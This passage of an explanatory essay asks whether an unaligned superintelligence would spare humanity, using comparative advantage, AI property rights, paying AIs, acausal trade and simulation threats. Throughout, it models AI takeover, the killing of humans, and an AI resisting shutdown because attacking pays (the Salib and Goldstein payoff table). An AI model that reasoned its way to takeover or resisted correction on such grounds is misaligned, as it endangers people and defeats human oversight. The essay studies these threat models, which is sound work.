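| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns. But Freedonia gives up 22.5 buns for every 10 hot dogs it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 15. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and they swap 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs for 30 buns, each ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for less work than making them all itself.

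Now suppose that Sylvania's fields would let Freedonia's machines make everything Freedonia needs in 20 hours. Freedonia saves one hour by trading with the Sylvanians and six by driving them out and taking their land. Trade is still better than ignoring them, but it is no longer the best option.

The world has roughly 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. Covered with solar panels in average sunlight, that area would supply about 76 kilowatts, enough to run and cool around 40 of today's most powerful AI chips. To justify using the land for food, a person would have to be worth more to the AI than those 40 chips. Growing the person's food under lamps would lower the number to about ten, which would still be hard for anyone to match.

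Comparative advantage implies that some wage would make a human worker worth hiring, but the wage might not buy enough food to live on. Even an unpaid worker can be a burden. A commenter on the post about horses imagines making dinner with $77 worth of ingredients when a toddler offers to do it instead. An AI might find human help a similar burden, because it would have to explain the work, check it and wait for it.

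A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that if AIs can fully replace people using fewer physical resources, it makes more sense to get rid of the people and use their resources for more AI labor. Another participant replies that full replacement is very uncertain, because being better at a narrowly defined job is not enough. That is true in a human economy, where people still pay to watch grandmasters play chess, even though programs beat all of them, because they care that the players are human. A strictly indifferent AI would not have that preference.

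*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that trade looks safe only if we assume both sides can refuse it. Ricardo's theory compares trading with being left alone, so it doesn't apply to those who lack that choice, as horses did. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal exchanged cloth and wine. If England's dictator conquered Portugal instead, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on him.

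Trade and seizure can also happen together. European colonists traded with Native Americans on a large scale but still took most of their land. For a time, the shell beads called wampum were even legal money in Massachusetts.

### Why nobody hires ants

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks it is misleading to say, as people often do, that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do many useful things for us in exchange for sugar, which is cheap. They could clean places we can't reach, or leave our kitchens before we poison them. She argues that we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return, whereas an AI could easily tell people both. Similarly, people and mosquitoes would both gain if we supplied the mosquitoes with cattle blood and they stopped biting us, but we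 have no way to make that agreement.

One reply is that ants lack much more than language. An ant that understood "stay out of the kitchen until March" would also have to remember it, plan around it and persuade the rest of the colony. Humans might also be unable to do what a superintelligence needed, however clearly it explained the job. Another reply is that being able to communicate doesn't guarantee trade. People communicate fairly well with dogs and horses but own them rather than trade with them. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, but they forced them to work instead of trading with them.

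Humans might also be easier to replace than ants. Nobody can build a robot as small, cheap and capable as an ant, but a superintelligence could presumably build something better than a human worker. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

Grace seems right that our treatment of ants is poor evidence about trade between beings who can talk to each other. But her argument shows only that trade with an AI would be possible. Trade with humans would still have to be worth more to the AI than the land they occupy.

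### Property, contracts and payments

Laws could make seizing human property less attractive to AIs. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, expects AIs to respect property rights, so that humans could retire peacefully on what they own. Pensioners could not defend their savings by force, but younger workers rarely support robbing them, partly because a law that failed pensioners might fail everyone else too. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* doubts that AIs would protect humans in the same way, since European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still subdued the peoples they colonized. An AI without rivals would also not need the law's protection.

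Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes conflict between people and AI systems more likely. An AI system is legally its developer's property. If its goals match the developer's by only 40 percent, the developer would prefer a system that matches by 80 percent, and so has a reason to switch the AI off or reprogram it. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to stop it. In their model, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

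The following table gives an AI's payoffs in a simple game of this kind. People's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | People stay peaceful | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays peaceful | 3 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 5 | 1 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. Threatening it with punishment achieves little, because it already expects people to switch it off. They also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would help, since people could not credibly promise to honor it as AIs grew more powerful. A contract in which both sides promised never to destroy each other would be useless too, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

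In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use on its own projects. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and an attack by either side would rule out future deals.

If those deals were worth 20 to each side over the years, mutual peace would be worth 23 instead of 3. Attacking would still be better against an opponent who was certain to attack. But the AI would now do better by staying peaceful if it thought there was more than about a 5 percent chance that people would too.

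This is a good argument about an AI that could lose a war, or win one only with heavy losses. Salib and Goldstein are writing about such systems, since their model requires only moderate power. An unopposed superintelligence could take everything no matter what people did, and if taking everything were worth 30 to it, it would not settle for 23. Salib and Goldstein expect trade with humans to remain valuable for longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage, but that still depends on whether human labor is worth more than the land and energy people use.

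Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, made related proposals in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He wants to give AIs an income and decent treatment, and to pay them for work or for evidence that they or other AIs are misaligned. An AI that proved its own misalignment might get a million dollars. He also wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest certain reward to a gamble on a huge one. Similarly, he thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies because most people there have a lot to lose.

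MacAskill imagines an AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If every dollar is worth the same to the AI, it would prefer a deal only if the deal offered more than $500 trillion. If instead each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to it, and a failed takeover would leave it with one dollar, then a successful takeover would bring 15 tenfold increases. A 50 percent chance of 15 increases is worth as much to the AI as a certain 7.5, so it would prefer any guaranteed payment above about $32 million to the gamble.

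Risk aversion stops helping once an AI is almost certain to succeed. If the same AI had a 99.9 percent chance of taking over, it would want about $966 trillion. MacAskill says his proposal is for fairly early AIs, not for a superintelligence that could take over with certainty. Deals could still matter a lot if they kept early AIs peaceful, or led them to expose other AIs, before any AI could act unopposed.

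The early AIs would also have to believe the offers. Unlike a person, an AI currently has no right to go to court if it isn't paid. It might suspect that the offer was a test, and that researchers had already run the same experiment 10,000 times. MacAskill thinks developers could largely overcome both problems. His plan requires training to produce the right attitude to risk, which is itself an alignment problem, though perhaps an easier one than making an AI care about people.

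### People as future rivals

Human abilities could also give an AI a reason to kill people, who might otherwise build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them, partly because they would keep looking for ways around surveillance.

Christiano replies that guarding people would take a negligible share of a powerful AI's resources, which is convincing if the AI has already expanded into space. If guarding each person took a kilowatt, guarding everyone would take 8 trillion watts, or one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. But that would be 40 percent of the power available to an AI whose industry was only as large as humanity's is now. Such an AI could save most of that power by closing the advanced chip factories and guarding the large data centers, because people with farms and bicycles but no computers would pose little danger to it.

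However, a strictly indifferent AI would choose whichever option used fewer resources or involved less risk, even if the difference was tiny, so it would not guard people forever if killing them once was easier. Christiano's reply therefore shows mainly that a small reason to keep people alive would outweigh the danger they posed. For an indifferent AI, that reason would have to come from something other than its final goals.

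### Selling people to aliens

The most unusual suggestions involve alien buyers. An AI spreading through space might one day meet aliens who felt sorry for its creators and would pay to have them back. It could scan human brains before destroying them and store the scans in case anybody wanted them. If storing everyone used a trillionth of the AI's resources, and it saw a 1 percent chance of finding a buyer, the scans would be worth keeping if it expected a buyer to pay the equivalent of more than one ten-billionth of the AI's resources.

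Soares finds this plausible but doesn't consider it a reason for optimism, because everyone would still die first, and what happened to the scans would depend on the aliens' kindness and competence. Greenblatt is more hopeful. In the comments on Soares's post, he says such scenarios are likely enough that an AI would keep people alive if that used very few resources. Another commenter asks why aliens would want humans in a zoo if the AI did not. The likely answer is that there might be many alien civilizations, and only one would need to be interested.

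### Bargains without contact

Some people think an AI could also bargain with civilizations too far away to ever exchange messages with. They call this acausal trade, because neither side's actions can affect the other. Imagine two players in separate rooms, each with a computer that perfectly predicts what the other will do. If each player adopted the policy of cooperating only if their computer predicted that the other would follow the same policy, both would cooperate without communicating. Similarly, an AI that wanted paperclips might spare humanity because it predicted that a distant civilization that valued people would make paperclips in return.

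A related idea doesn't depend on perfect predictions. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents that reason much as the AI does. By being generous to others, the AI would get evidence that agents like it were being generous too, and some of them might control things it wanted. Christiano considers such arguments quite strong when the AI would have to give up only a tiny share of its resources. Soares says this second idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

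Soares accepts that a very intelligent AI might cooperate with a distant partner, but only if doing so furthered its goals. It would not cooperate with a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would do the same thing whether or not the AI cooperated. He thinks humans would be much like the rock, since they could not understand an AI well enough to make their decision to release it depend on whether it would later keep its side of a bargain. An alien civilization might be able to do that, but it would have many things to bargain for besides human survival.

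### Ten planets for good behavior

An AI might also spare people because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that someone was watching. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a plan based on this possibility. If humans build a safe superintelligence, their descendants would run many realistic simulations of civilizations about to build AI. A simulated AI that took over but permanently committed to not interfering with people on Earth would receive ten real planets. One that harmed people, or first tried to find out whether it was in a simulation, would get at best a computer to run on.

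An AI that took over our world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it would lose one planet by sparing people in reality and gain ten by sparing them in a simulation, it should spare them as long as it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in 11. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might care more about the delay to its expansion than about the planet. He estimates that a year's delay would reduce what the AI could reach by at most one part in 100 million, and thinks people would readily give up enough of their own resources to make up for it.

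One objection is that a superintelligence would be hard to fool. *Distinguishing test from training* asks readers to imagine slow, dim aliens running a copy of the reader's mind through a series of simulations, and to work out how the copy would know when it had reached the real world. The objection is persuasive for simulations that people could build now, but weaker against Matolcsi's plan, in which a far more advanced civilization tests a young AI that must commit itself before it has become much smarter.

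Soares raises a different objection in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He thinks the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about real paperclips, because it would choose whichever policy led to the most of them. The plan then amounts to acausal trade between a world where humanity survives and one where it does not. The survivors would have to give up resources in exchange for the rescue, and Soares doubts they would have enough.

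His reasoning assumes that reality splits into branches whenever a quantum event could go more than one way. A person's estimate that humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving may differ from the share of branches in which it survives. Similarly, someone unsure whether a coin has two heads might give tails some chance, even if the coin does have two heads and can never land tails. Suppose survival would have required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Survivors would then exist in only one branch in 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and everything they owned would not buy a single star for humanity in the other branches. They would also have many other doomed populations to rescue, and other AIs would be making them competing offers.

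Matolcsi answers that the outcome can hardly be that fixed, because illnesses, elections and wars could all affect it over several years. If it were, he adds, Soares's work on AI safety could make almost no difference, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares agrees that 75 lucky events would very probably be enough if they started 50 years ago, since different people would then have been born. His best guess is that they would not be enough now if Earth is otherwise doomed, but he hasn't thought about it in detail. He still thinks it's fair to say that AI will kill everyone, with the caveat that aliens might pay for the scans.

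Matolcsi calls his argument a strong case against assigning more than an 80 percent chance to AI killing literally everyone. He doesn't think the plan would make a takeover safe. An AI in a race for control might kill billions of people before it worried about simulators, or might not take the idea seriously. Other simulators might want the AI to do something completely different.

The plan also relies on a promise that nobody can enforce. Matolcsi wants to commit his future self to keeping it, because he worries that after a million safe years he will no longer see why he should give up ten planets. One critic compares this to a child who vows to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replies that a rich adult would usually keep a solemn childhood vow to spend one part in 100 million of his money that way, and that his plan requires no more than this. The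 AI would not know whether people would keep the promise. If it put the chance that they would at 50 percent, as one commenter on the post suggests, in the example with ten planets it would spare people only if it thought the chance of being in one of these simulations was above one in six.
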